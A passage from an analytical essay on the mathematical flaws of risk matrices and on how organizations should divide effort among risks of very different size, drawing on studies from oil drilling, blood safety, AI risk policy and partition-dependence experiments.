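Much of the error in the comparison of A and B comes from multiplying the scores. Krisper explains why using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales. Weights and probabilities are measured on ratio scales, where it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. Likelihood and severity scores are ordinal, so the numbers stand for ranked labels like "unlikely" and "major". Multiplying "unlikely" by "major" makes no sense, but replacing the words with 2 and 4 makes the calculation look reasonable.

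Adding ordinal scores isn't generally valid either, but it works if each band on a scale is a constant number of times larger than the one before. A risk's score is then roughly the logarithm of its real value. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding two scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the real values. Multiplying the scores instead multiplies two logarithms, which gives no useful quantity.

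The British likelihood bands already grow roughly fivefold. Suppose the severity bands did too, so that level 1 covered 1 to 5 deaths, level 2 covered 5 to 25, and so on. One death would be at level 1 and 2 million deaths at level 10. Adding the likelihood and severity levels would then give risk A a score of 5 + 1 = 6 and risk B a score of 2 + 10 = 12. The six-step difference represents a factor of 5 to the power of 6, or about 16,000, which is fairly close to the true factor of 33,000. Multiplying the levels would also rank B first, but it would rank some other risks on the same scale incorrectly. For example, a 50% chance of 300 deaths has likelihood 5 and severity 4, and a 0.5% chance of 900,000 deaths has likelihood 2 and severity 9. The second risk has more expected deaths, 4,500 compared with 150, but multiplying ranks it lower, at 18 compared with 20. Adding ranks it higher, at 11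 compared with 9.

Sums of this kind are still approximate. With fivefold bands, two risks with the same total can differ by a factor of up to 25, and a risk whose total is one point higher than another's can be the smaller one. If the totals differ by at least two points, the risk with the higher total is always larger. This guarantee holds only if every band has both a lower and an upper limit.

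Adding the original scores instead of multiplying them would still have ranked the risks in the wrong order, because 5 + 3 is more than 2 + 5. The expert survey's severity levels don't grow by a constant factor, so the scale has to change as well as the operation.

This wouldn't necessarily require a bigger grid. Five severity levels that each cover a hundredfold range would stretch from one death to ten billion, more than the world's population. One step in severity would then be worth nearly three steps in likelihood, so a designer would multiply the severity score by three before adding it to the likelihood score. A would score 5 + 3 = 8 and B would score 2 + 12 = 14. Risks in the same cell could still differ by a factor of 500, compared with 50,000 for the cell next to B's in the original grid.

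*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposed logarithmic axes for this reason and used a hypothetical example to show that they better separate hazards that vary widely in size. According to Krisper, carmakers already use a similar method to analyse hazards. It rates severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation on roughly logarithmic scales, adds the three ranks and converts the total into a required level of safety engineering. The boundaries between levels still matter a great deal, because moving a borderline case from the top level to the next one down can halve the cost of developing the product. Analysts can sometimes change the exposure rating by counting how often a situation occurs instead of how long it lasts.

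Weights also need a justification. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix and calls its scores weighted products, but each printed number is the sum of 0.4 times the likelihood score and 0.6 times the severity score. These weights would suit a grid in which each likelihood band was five times the one below it and each severity band about eleven times. Wall found no explanation for the weights or the scores.

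### Evidence from blood banks and oil wells

Cox's proofs show how a risk matrix can distort a ranking, but not how often this happens. That depends on which risks organizations put on their grids and how they draw the bands.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the worse-than-chance problem in real data. Using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996, they placed twelve infections that donated blood can transmit on a matrix adapted from one used by Britain's National Health Service. The data suited the test because the most dangerous infections were the rarest. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that frequency always fell as severity rose.

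Range compression was easy to find. Calculated risks in the green category varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. But none of the twelve infections was in the wrong order. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was rated medium and had a calculated risk of 90, far above anything in green. The researchers produced a reversal only by generating four artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was genuine but that its practical scope was limited in these data.

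This dataset is small, and it probably makes matrices look better than they generally are. The researchers used logarithmic bands on both axes, which many organizations don't do. They also had to assign the severity values by judgement, in powers of ten, so the "real" sizes of the risks depend partly on their choices. Still, the study shows that a strong negative correlation doesn't by itself make a carefully scaled matrix useless.

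In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched an archive of petroleum-engineering papers and found 407 published since 2000 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept those that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, removed repeated examples and were left with 30 examples. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. Eight were structured so that a risk in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than the risks in red cells.

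Thomas and colleagues adapted their main example from a 2010 article by Pritchard and colleagues in the magazine *World Oil*. It concerns three things that can go wrong when a well loses drilling fluid. The financial losses below are the midpoints of their bands, except the $50 million for a blowout, which Thomas and colleagues assumed because the top band has no upper limit.

| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Score, 6 = worst | Score, 1 = worst |
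|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout has the largest expected loss but comes last under the usual scoring. Its severity score would be the same if it cost $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout, because the top band includes every loss above $20 million.

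The last column shows that reversing the scales can change the ranking, a flaw that Thomas and colleagues believed nobody had identified before. Five of the 30 papers numbered their scales in the opposite direction, so that 1 was worst and the lowest product had the highest priority. Doing so here moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The ranking changes because the scores are multiplied; if they are added, the order is the same in either direction.

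Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands. When each probability band grew by a factor of 2.15, the well-control problem ranked first. When the factor was 2.25, severe fluid losses ranked first. A company has no scientific basis for preferring either factor, so the order of a manager's priorities could depend on a choice that the matrix's designer made without much thought.

Another measure, the "lie factor", divides the proportional change in a real quantity by the proportional change in its score. In the drilling example, moving from consequence level 3 to level 4 raises the typical loss from $625,000 to $3 million, which gives a lie factor of 11.4. One of the papers had an average factor of 5,935 on its probability axis. A high lie factor does not necessarily mean a scale is bad. Logarithmic scales are the best remedy for range compression, and they also have high lie factors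 because they represent large differences with small steps. The more serious complaint is that the distortion varies across a matrix.

The 30 papers also defined the same words differently. One defined "frequent" as more than once a year and another as more than once in ten years. In the six papers with enough data to check, 83% of probability scores were in the middle of the scale, whereas an even spread over a five-point scale would put 60% there. If people were avoiding the extremes, that would make range compression worse. However, only 52% of consequence scores were in the middle.

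Engineers published these 30 papers as examples to promote or explain a method. The papers don't record what companies did next, and a company might have dealt with the blowout first whatever its score. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, knew of no scientific evaluation of their accuracy or predictive power. That is poor support for such a common tool, but it also means that nobody has measured how much harm matrices do. Measuring it would require scores from a large set of real risk registers, independent estimates of the size of each risk, and records of what the organizations spent.

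### The case for keeping the matrix

Risk matrices are cheap and quick to use. A group of managers can fill one in during a meeting, while a full quantitative assessment, as Krisper describes it, requires plausible ranges for each input, a computer simulation that combines them, and a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of loss. For a minor hazard such as a wet floor in an office kitchen, the simulation would cost more than fixing the problem.

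*What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) makes the fullest case for them. Talbot, a practitioner who helped build a software platform for making matrices, argues that they help organizations rate risks consistently and prompt discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. In Talbot's view, it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth. Talbot adds that the manager decides what to do about a risk, and that a matrix is meant to be one of several tools, alongside precise descriptions of each risk and an analysis of what each measure would cost and achieve.

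Several of these points are fair. Even Thomas and colleagues concede in a footnote that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people to discuss risks will help. Cox is right that ratings alone can't guide resource allocation, since they don't show how much an extra dollar would reduce each risk. However, a perfectly accurate list of expected losses has the same limitation.

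The argument about third and fourth place is weaker when harms differ by orders of magnitude. As the bank example showed, ratings matter most at the cut-off that decides which risks senior leaders see. If A-type risks fill the top ten, B may never reach the people who could question its score. Adding and multiplying scores can also rank risks differently. Scores of 5 and 1 have a larger sum than scores of 2 and 3, but a smaller product. Talbot is therefore wrong to write that the two methods give the same practical result when setting priorities. Talbot comes closer to the truth elsewhere, saying that multiplying likelihood by consequence sets matrices up to fail.

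A matrix is safer to use if severity serves as a warning independent of the combined score. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that a matrix can highlight high-consequence issues for more detailed consideration. An organization could, for instance, send every risk at severity level 5 to a specialist team, whatever its likelihood. Risk B would then get proper analysis even with a score of 10. The team would also receive some near-impossible scenarios, but rejecting those takes much less effort than recovering from a catastrophe that was ranked eleventh in the register.

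### Estimates for AI risks

One objection to these mathematical results is that they assume somebody knows the real likelihood and severity of each risk. For many AI risks nobody does, and a precise-looking number may be more misleading than a label.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary or inconsistent. It cites evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, often gave the same incident different severity ratings. The paper proposes using only the order of severity instead. Its method takes incidents from another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, ranks the kinds of harm by severity, and computes how concentrated each category is with a variant of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated,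 so the paper recommends dealing with these most urgently. The ranking by concentration stayed stable when Vei and colleagues changed the severity order or added errors to the data.

Ranking severity without assigning numerical values avoids claiming that one harm is exactly 3.7 times as bad as another, but it also discards how much worse one harm is than another, which matters most here. Vei and colleagues explain that on purely ordinal data, their metric is a linear transformation of the older Criticality Index, which computes an average rank. An average treats each step between levels as equal. Suppose one category has ten incidents at level 3 of the expert survey's scale, and another has nine at level 2 and one at level 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.3, even though the second includes an event that killed over a million people. The method also uses only incidents that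 have already happened, so it doesn't account for catastrophes that haven't happened yet. It seems better suited to comparing familiar harms than to deciding how much attention biological weapons deserve.

In a review covering the most capable general-purpose models, Ziosi and colleagues cite Cox and others to warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision, particularly when organizations use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. They also describe attempts to produce better numbers. In one method, researchers choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of steps, estimate how likely each step would be without AI, and then use tests of AI models to estimate how much AI changes that likelihood. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk, a field with far more data than most.

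The review identifies three unsolved problems. Risk models have to cover how dangers interact, although there is little historical data on some of them. Researchers need a way to combine very different kinds of evidence, such as incident reports, usage records, and studies of how much a model helps somebody cause harm. They also need to present results that decision-makers can use without losing sight of the uncertainty, which is difficult when one risk consists of many interacting scenarios. Discrimination and human rights violations are hard to express as clear estimates at all.

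Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk scores, matrices, probability distributions and other adequate formats. One of its examples is a matrix entry with "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Another gives a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The ranges are much more useful for comparing risks, because they show how uncertain each estimate is and let others redo the arithmetic.

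Rough probability ranges are often enough to rank risks. Suppose experts' estimates of the probability of risk B run from 0.001% to 5%. Its expected deaths then lie between 20 and 100,000, but every value is far above A's 0.3. B would fall below A only if its probability were less than about one in seven million. An organization can therefore be very unsure about the size of a catastrophic risk and still know that its rank in the matrix is wrong. Some risks may be too uncertain even for this. Ziosi and colleagues note that relevant historical data are absent for loss of control over AI systems. If estimates differ by a factor of millions, no choice of scale or format will produce a dependable ranking.

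## How effort should be divided when harms differ greatly

An organization that knew the expected loss of every risk would still have to decide how much to spend on each. Suppose one risk has an expected loss of $100 million, and another $1 million of work would reduce it by 1%. A second risk has an expected loss of $10 million, but the same work would halve it. The work would reduce expected losses by $1 million on the first risk and $5 million on the second, so the next $1 million should go to the second.

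Repeating this comparison for every unit of money gives the *marginal rule*. People usually do the cheapest and most effective work first, so each extra unit spent on a risk reduces it by less than the one before. The organization should keep moving money to wherever it would cut expected loss most, until the last unit spent on each funded risk cuts expected loss by the same amount. A risk gets nothing if even the first unit spent on it would cut expected loss by less than that amount. The marginal rule can serve as the standard for judging whether attention is misdirected.

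Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, used simulations to measure how much risk reduction is lost by choosing risks by size alone. The conditions favoured simple formulas such as probability times impact, because the components were independent and no measure affected another. Even so, the formulas sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with budgets so small that they covered very few risks. Size probably matters more for AI, because if harms differ ten-thousandfold and the cost of reducing them only tenfold, size will decide most comparisons.

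*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives an example in which the largest risk doesn't get the most money. A hypothetical manufacturer sorts its databases by the cost and probability of a breach, using a grid like a risk matrix but with dollar figures in the cells. It then spends $1 million at a time on each database until the next million would reduce the expected loss by less than $1 million. A database with an expected loss of $80 million gets $3 million, while one with an expected loss of $20 million gets $4 million. The example assumes that the most vulnerable databases are the easiest to fix, so $3 million cuts the $80 million loss to $1.25 million, and a fourth million would save only about $600,000. The other database's expected loss falls more slowly, and the fourth million spent on it saves just enough to cover its cost.

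The same paper describes an extension that also counts losses to other firms and individuals. For a developer whose model might help a stranger make a weapon, those losses would make up nearly the whole total.

### Two ways that effort can reduce a loss

How much more effort a large risk deserves depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that *x* units of effort reduce an expected loss of *L* to *L*/(1 + *x*), so one unit halves the loss and nine units cut it to a tenth. Further effort reduces the loss at a rate of *L*/(1 + *x*)². For this rate to be equal across risks, 1 + *x* must be proportional to the square root of *L*. If one expected loss is 10,000 times another, 1 + *x* should be 100 times as large. With a large budget, that means roughly 100 times the effort.

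If an organization divides 100 units of effort evenly among 24 risks, one with an expected loss of 10,000 and the others with 1 each, each risk gets about 4.2 units and the total expected loss is about 1,940. The best split gives the first 99 units to the large risk, because each of those units reduces expected loss more there than it would anywhere else. Dividing the last unit by the same rule brings the large risk to 99.8 units and the total expected loss to about 122, about one-sixteenth of the loss under the even split.

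In the second case, *x* units of effort leave a loss of *L* times *e* to the power of −*x*, where *e* is about 2.718. Each unit removes about 63% of the remaining loss. The best split now brings every risk down to the same remaining loss. The first 9.2 units go to the large risk, reducing its loss from 10,000 to 1, and any further effort is divided equally among all 24 risks. With any budget of at least 9.2 units, the large risk therefore gets 9.2 more than each of the others. With 100 units, it gets 13.0 and the others get 3.8 each. With 1,000 units, it gets 50.5 and the others get 41.3 each, which is close to even.

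This second curve, an exponential, is familiar from the theory of searching for hidden objects. Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) studied how to divide limited effort between two related tasks, and de Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended the theory. De Guenin considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other uses. It would suit an AI risk if each independent check removed the same share of what the others missed. The first curve would suit a risk whose remaining flaws become harder and harder to find. Neither curve comes from data on AI, so a nearly even budget doesn't prove that an organization's priorities are bad. Such a budget could be right for a well-funded organization whose risks follow the second curve.

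Saeri and colleagues give another rule, which is to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. They attribute it to the ISO 31000 standard. The table shows this rule applied to the same 24 risks.

| Division of effort | Loss left on first curve, 100 units | Loss left on first curve, 10,000 units | Loss left on second curve, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1,940 | 24 | 155 |
| Proportional to expected loss | 122 | 12.5 | 23 |
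| Best | 122 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Proportional allocation works almost perfectly on the first curve when money is short, because nearly all of it should go to the large risk. With 10,000 units, it leaves eight times as much loss as the best split, because it gives each small risk about one unit instead of about 80.

Press found a similar result for security screening in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. In the model, screeners look for one dangerous person in a large population and don't keep track of whom they have already checked. If they screen people in proportion to their probability of being dangerous, they need as many checks on average as if they chose at random, because they keep rechecking the same innocent people. The best rate is proportional to the square root of the probability. Someone nine times as likely to be dangerous (the ratio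 in Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*) should be checked three times as often. An organization that records its safety work can keep track of what it has already checked, but the first curve leads to nearly the same mathematics when budgets are very large.

ISO 31000 is closer to the marginal rule than to proportional allocation. ISO (2018) tells organizations to balance the benefits of each possible treatment against its costs, effort and disadvantages. It does not say, in that clause or in the one on allocating resources, that effort should be proportional to harm.

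To apply the marginal rule, an organization must estimate what each measure would achieve, which is often harder than estimating the risk itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a partial solution for cyberattacks. Its step-by-step models of attacks show where attackers face bottlenecks and where defensive spending might help most.

Both curves also assume that organizations can reduce each risk separately. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, explains that working down a priority list does not maximize the benefit when the results of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the top two measures on a developer's list are filters that use the same detection technique. If the technique fails, both filters fail, so a cautious developer might fund one of them and a different kind of safeguard from lower on the list.

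### Uncertain probabilities and irreversible harm

Estimates of the expected loss from a rare catastrophe may be little better than guesses. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel events rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's probabilities as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. If the probability of a disaster could be one in a thousand or one in ten million, its expected loss varies by a factor of 10,000, and a budget based on that figure depends largely on who makes the estimate.

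This is a reason to be cautious about the figures, but not to ignore the risk. If those two probabilities are equally credible, their average is about one in 2,000, so the expected loss is still half of what the higher estimate implies. Diminishing returns also reduce the effect of errors. Overestimating a loss a hundredfold leads to roughly ten times too much effort relative to other risks on the first curve, and adds only 4.6 units on the second.

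The largest of 24 rough estimates is more likely than the others to be too high, so an organization that spends everything on the top risk may be responding mainly to an error. To guard against this, it can adjust extreme estimates towards better-supported ones and spend some of its early money on learning more about the risks, though neither step would lead it to divide its money evenly among them.

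Another common reason to give catastrophes extra weight is that some are irreversible. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that after an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could never recover its full potential, nobody could learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. Some researchers therefore want to prioritize preventing such events, even improbable ones, while also working on current harms.

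Expected loss already accounts for much of the importance of irreversibility, because a permanent harm includes everything that people lose afterwards. Irreversibility mostly affects when the work has to be done. A bank can respond to a wave of fraud after it starts, so it can hold some money back until it knows more. If nobody can undo a disaster, all the useful work has to happen before it. The same is true of some much smaller harms, such as a patient's death after a wrong diagnosis or the leak of a fingerprint, which nobody can reissue.

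The case for spending heavily on catastrophic risk doesn't depend on how much weight future generations should get, which is disputed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1% a year was justified even with no value placed on future generations. The right amount still depends on how well the spending works, which an organization also needs to know to apply the marginal rule.

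### Duties, rights and people harmed now

A company can't defend leaving customers' records exposed by telling a regulator that the money would prevent more harm elsewhere. ISO likewise says that the justification for treating a risk is broader than economics and should take account of all the organization's obligations, voluntary commitments and stakeholders' views. Many people would go further and say that an employer wrongs an applicant by rejecting them because of their race, whatever good it does with the money it saved on testing.

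An organization can respect such duties by setting a minimum for particular risks and dividing the rest of its budget by the marginal rule. Suppose the law requires at least one unit of effort on each of the 23 small risks in the first example. The large risk then gets 77 units, and the total loss rises from 122 to about 140. If the minimum is three units, the large risk gets 31 and the total loss is about 318, which is much worse than under the best split but about a sixth of the loss under the even split. Rights also don't all favour the smaller risks, since the people an engineered pathogen would kill have rights too.

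A related complaint is that concern about future catastrophes takes attention from people AI is already harming. Raman and colleagues worry that a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced, sometimes futuristic, capabilities leaves less attention for current hazards. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses defined by capability. After consultations, they broadened it to include harms such as large-scale discrimination.

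Adding up expected losses ignores who suffers them. An organization could correct this by giving more weight to losses suffered by disadvantaged people, but only an enormous weight would justify equal effort on two risks that differ by a factor of 10,000. On the first curve, giving a harm ten times the weight roughly triples the effort it deserves.

The marginal rule provides a stronger argument for working on present harms. A company can test a hiring tool for bias, change it and check whether the change worked, while the first million dollars spent on a speculative danger may achieve nothing measurable. Where this is true, some present harms should be funded ahead of much larger future ones, even if they get no extra weight for being present.

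### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that treating risks separately could hide the worst outcome. Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe what Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* risk, in which one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken economic, political and other systems until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

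Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has damaged trust in institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders efforts to restore order, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

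If this hypothesis is right, many registers understate familiar harms. Suppose a disinformation campaign does little direct damage but raises the probability of a disaster that would kill 2 million people by 0.01 percentage points. That adds 200 expected deaths, which analysts will miss if they consider only the direct damage. This is a reason to include indirect effects when calculating expected loss, rather than to abandon the calculation.

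Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The second is that cumulative effects are very hard to predict, which Kasirzadeh treats as a reason to monitor for warning signs. The second reply is more convincing, because the pandemic disrupted the whole world but caused nothing like a permanent collapse. The 2040 scenario also includes AI-designed pathogens and the attack on power grids, which would already rank near the top of most severity scales, so it doesn't show that privacy breaches and deepfakes would be enough by themselves to cause a collapse.

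Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to how social risks compound and to how superintelligent systems might fail. The paper doesn't estimate how likely either path is, so it gives little reason to prefer an equal split. Its monitoring proposal is easier to defend. Separate bodies would watch particular sectors and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. A central authority would oversee advanced AI development.

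Tipping points would also complicate the marginal rule. If a safeguard achieves nothing until it is large enough to keep a system below its threshold, the first unit of effort looks worthless, and someone applying the rule one unit at a time will put that effort elsewhere. Planners would have to compare whole packages of measures instead.

### Fixed limits on intolerable risk

Some harms may be so bad that an organization shouldn't trade them against others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds this principle in the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable and prohibit them instead of managing them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to defining thresholds at which severe risks from AI would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The governments of 27 countries and the EU also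 said they intended to define such thresholds.

An organization can apply fixed limits before the marginal rule. It first brings each risk below its limit or stops the activity that causes it, then spends the remaining budget where it reduces expected loss most. As with NIST's stopping rule, reducing other risks more cheaply can't make up for exceeding a limit. A shortage of money doesn't excuse exceeding one either, because the organization can give up the product.

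No one can check a limit unless its terms are specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored 4% on setting a risk tolerance. It had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and promised to bring others to an "acceptable" level. The reviewers recommended that it state the maximum risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. Some recent laws define catastrophic harm in numbers, but a limit on risk also needs a probability.

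That again relies on the uncertain estimates that make expected loss unreliable. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, so that a company acts well before its best estimate reaches the intolerable level. The margin protects against moderate errors, but not against estimates that are wrong by a factor of thousands.

Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers instead judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from a baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Marginal risk is unrelated to the marginal rule. If the baseline is what rival models already make possible, each company can add a little risk and stay within its own limit while total risk keeps rising.

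Separate limits for different risks can also allow a high total risk. If each of 24 independent risks has a 0.1% chance of killing a million people, the chance that at least one does is about 2.4%. A company would therefore need a limit on its total risk as well as on each individual risk.

Limits are also less useful for setting priorities when they cover too much. Raman and colleagues consider eight categories, from CBRN weapons to toxicity and discrimination, and define intolerable risk broadly enough to include an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Each category may include harms that deserve a strict limit. But a company that treats the limits in all eight as equally absolute, and can't meet them all at once, still has to decide which to work on first.

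## Experiments on how people divide resources and read matrices

An organization that followed the marginal rule exactly would reach the same budget however its list divided the risks, because splitting privacy into five entries doesn't change how much harm the next dollar prevents. But people who rely on judgement tend to spread money, choices or probability evenly over whatever categories they see, so changing the categories can change the budget. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. Experiments on it are the most direct evidence on whether the form of a list can change priorities by itself, because researchers can assign the categories at random.

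### Six income brackets

*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports six studies of the effect. In the first, graduate students divided a university's financial aid among six brackets of family income. One group saw five brackets up to $75,000 and one above that, while the other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above. The researchers told both groups that the brackets were arbitrary. The first group gave 95.9% of the aid to families with incomes of $75,000 or less, and the second gave those families 47.7%.

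Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the study at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, which had set off campus protests by dropping its need-blind admissions policy in 2013. They thought people with strong views about financial aid might resist the effect. They randomly assigned 121 people, mostly undergraduates, to one of the two tables and told them they could give any bracket 0% or 100%. The average answers were as follows.

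| Brackets split at the low end | Share of aid | Brackets split at the high end | Share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | 32.6% | Up to $75,000 | 49.4% |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000 to $85,000 | 22.5% |
| $30,000 to $45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000 to $100,000 | 13.7% |
| $45,000 to $60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000 to $120,000 | 7.5% |
| $60,000 to $75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000 to $145,000 | 4.7% |
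| Over $75,000 | 5.3% | Over $145,000 | 2.2% |

Families earning more than $75,000 received 5.3% of the money when the table listed them as one bracket and about 51% when it split them into five. Both groups of participants ordered the brackets sensibly, on average giving the most to the poorest and less to each higher one, but the difference between the tables still shifted almost half the budget. A company could likewise rank its risks correctly while the way it lists them determines how much each one gets.

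Participants may have reasonably treated the brackets as information. The scenario didn't say how many applicants fell into each bracket, so they could have assumed that a university would only split a range with many applicants in it. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. Xing and colleagues showed 98 people both tables side by side and had them choose one according to whether their student number was odd or even. Participants could therefore see that the brackets carried no information, but the gap hardly changed, at 93.0% against 51.7%. Students who received financial aid were as susceptible as the others.

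### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, reran three of the original studies with 607 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The financial aid effect was large again. The two groups' averages differed by 2.12 standard deviations, compared with 3.54 in 2005. (Psychologists usually call 0.8 large.)

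In the second study, the 2005 participants divided a hypothetical donation among five charitable funds, one international and four local. The international fund received 21% of the donation when all five funds appeared in one list, and 55% when the four local funds were grouped under a single "local" heading. Li found the same pattern, but the effect was about a third as large (0.43 standard deviations instead of 1.34).

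Unusually, reviewers accepted the plan for Li's replication before anyone collected data, so the hypotheses couldn't change to suit the results. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) includes a review by Leonardo Cohen, who thought some of the original methods weren't worth repeating. Cohen objected that the 2005 analysis used a test unsuited to percentages, which might explain its enormous effect. He also objected that many Mechanical Turk workers might never have heard of Duke University, whose aid budget they would be dividing. This suggests that Li's participants had little at stake. Wesleyan's students presumably cared much more, and they showed the effect just as clearly.

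For risk management, the most important question is whether expertise protects people from the effect of grouping. In the fifth study by Fox and colleagues, people chose wines from a menu grouped either by country or by grape, and those with more relevant experience were less affected by the grouping. Li found the grouping effect again but no sign that experience reduced it (*p* = 0.84). Cohen had also questioned measuring expertise by the number of bottles a person had consumed. Neither result is much evidence about a security officer with fifteen years in the job, but the only support for assuming that professionals are immune is one unreplicated finding about wine drinkers.

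Some tasks don't produce the effect in adults. In another of the 2005 studies, people picked candy from three bowls. Two kinds of candy each had their own bowl, and two other kinds shared the third. People who spread their choices across the bowls would take more of the two kinds that had their own. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 300 people, one of them closely matched to the original. They found no effect in adults and no clear effect in children.

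Williams, Zax and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior*, found a similar result when they asked people to help a puppet share food tokens fairly among four kinds of big cat in a zoo. Two kinds had a box each and the other two shared a third box, so giving each kind an equal share meant putting half the tokens in the first two boxes. With 12 tokens, 80 adults put an average of 6.16 in those two boxes, which was not significantly different from half. With five tokens, 81 other adults put in an average of 2.42, again about half, while children put in 2.90.

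The pattern makes sense if people rely on the categories when they have no clear standard of their own. Most adults know which candy they like, and anyone can count four animals. In the aid task, however, people agree that poorer families should get more but don't know how much more. Deciding on an AI risk budget seems closer to the aid task. Nearly everyone would rank biological weapons as more severe than profanity, but hardly anyone could say whether preventing biological weapons should get 30% or 90% of a safety budget.

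### One grave risk and ten minor ones

Suppose a developer faces one grave risk and ten minor ones. One version of its risk list has two entries, the grave risk and "other harms". The other has eleven, with a separate entry for each minor risk. Uninfluenced by either list, the developer's risk team would give the grave risk 90% of the budget.

Xing and colleagues describe such decisions as a compromise between people's own preferences and a pull towards equal shares. The simplest model of this is a weighted average. With a weight of 0.6 on equal shares, the grave risk gets 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66% of the budget on the short list. On the long list, an equal share is 9.1%, so the grave risk gets about 41%.

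The table shows the result for several weights and the expected loss that remains. The remaining loss is for a team with 100 units of effort, where the grave risk has an expected loss of 10,000 and each of the ten minor risks has an expected loss of 1. The team splits its effort for "other harms" equally among the minor risks, and returns diminish along the first curve in the previous section.

| Weight on equal shares | Grave risk's share, 2 entries | Grave risk's share, 11 entries | Loss left, 2 entries | Loss left, 11 entries |
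|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 115 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 66% | 130 | 152 |
| 0.6 | 66% | 41% | 152 | 237 |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 198 | 992 |

The middle rows are the most realistic. If the Wesleyan participants would ideally have given all the aid to families with incomes up to $75,000, a weight of about 0.3 would explain the answers in one group and about 0.6 in the other. No single weight fits both groups, so the model is rough. At 0.6, splitting the minor risks reduces the grave risk's budget by more than a third and raises the remaining loss by 56%. That would be a serious mistake, but not a ruinous one, because spending has diminishing returns.

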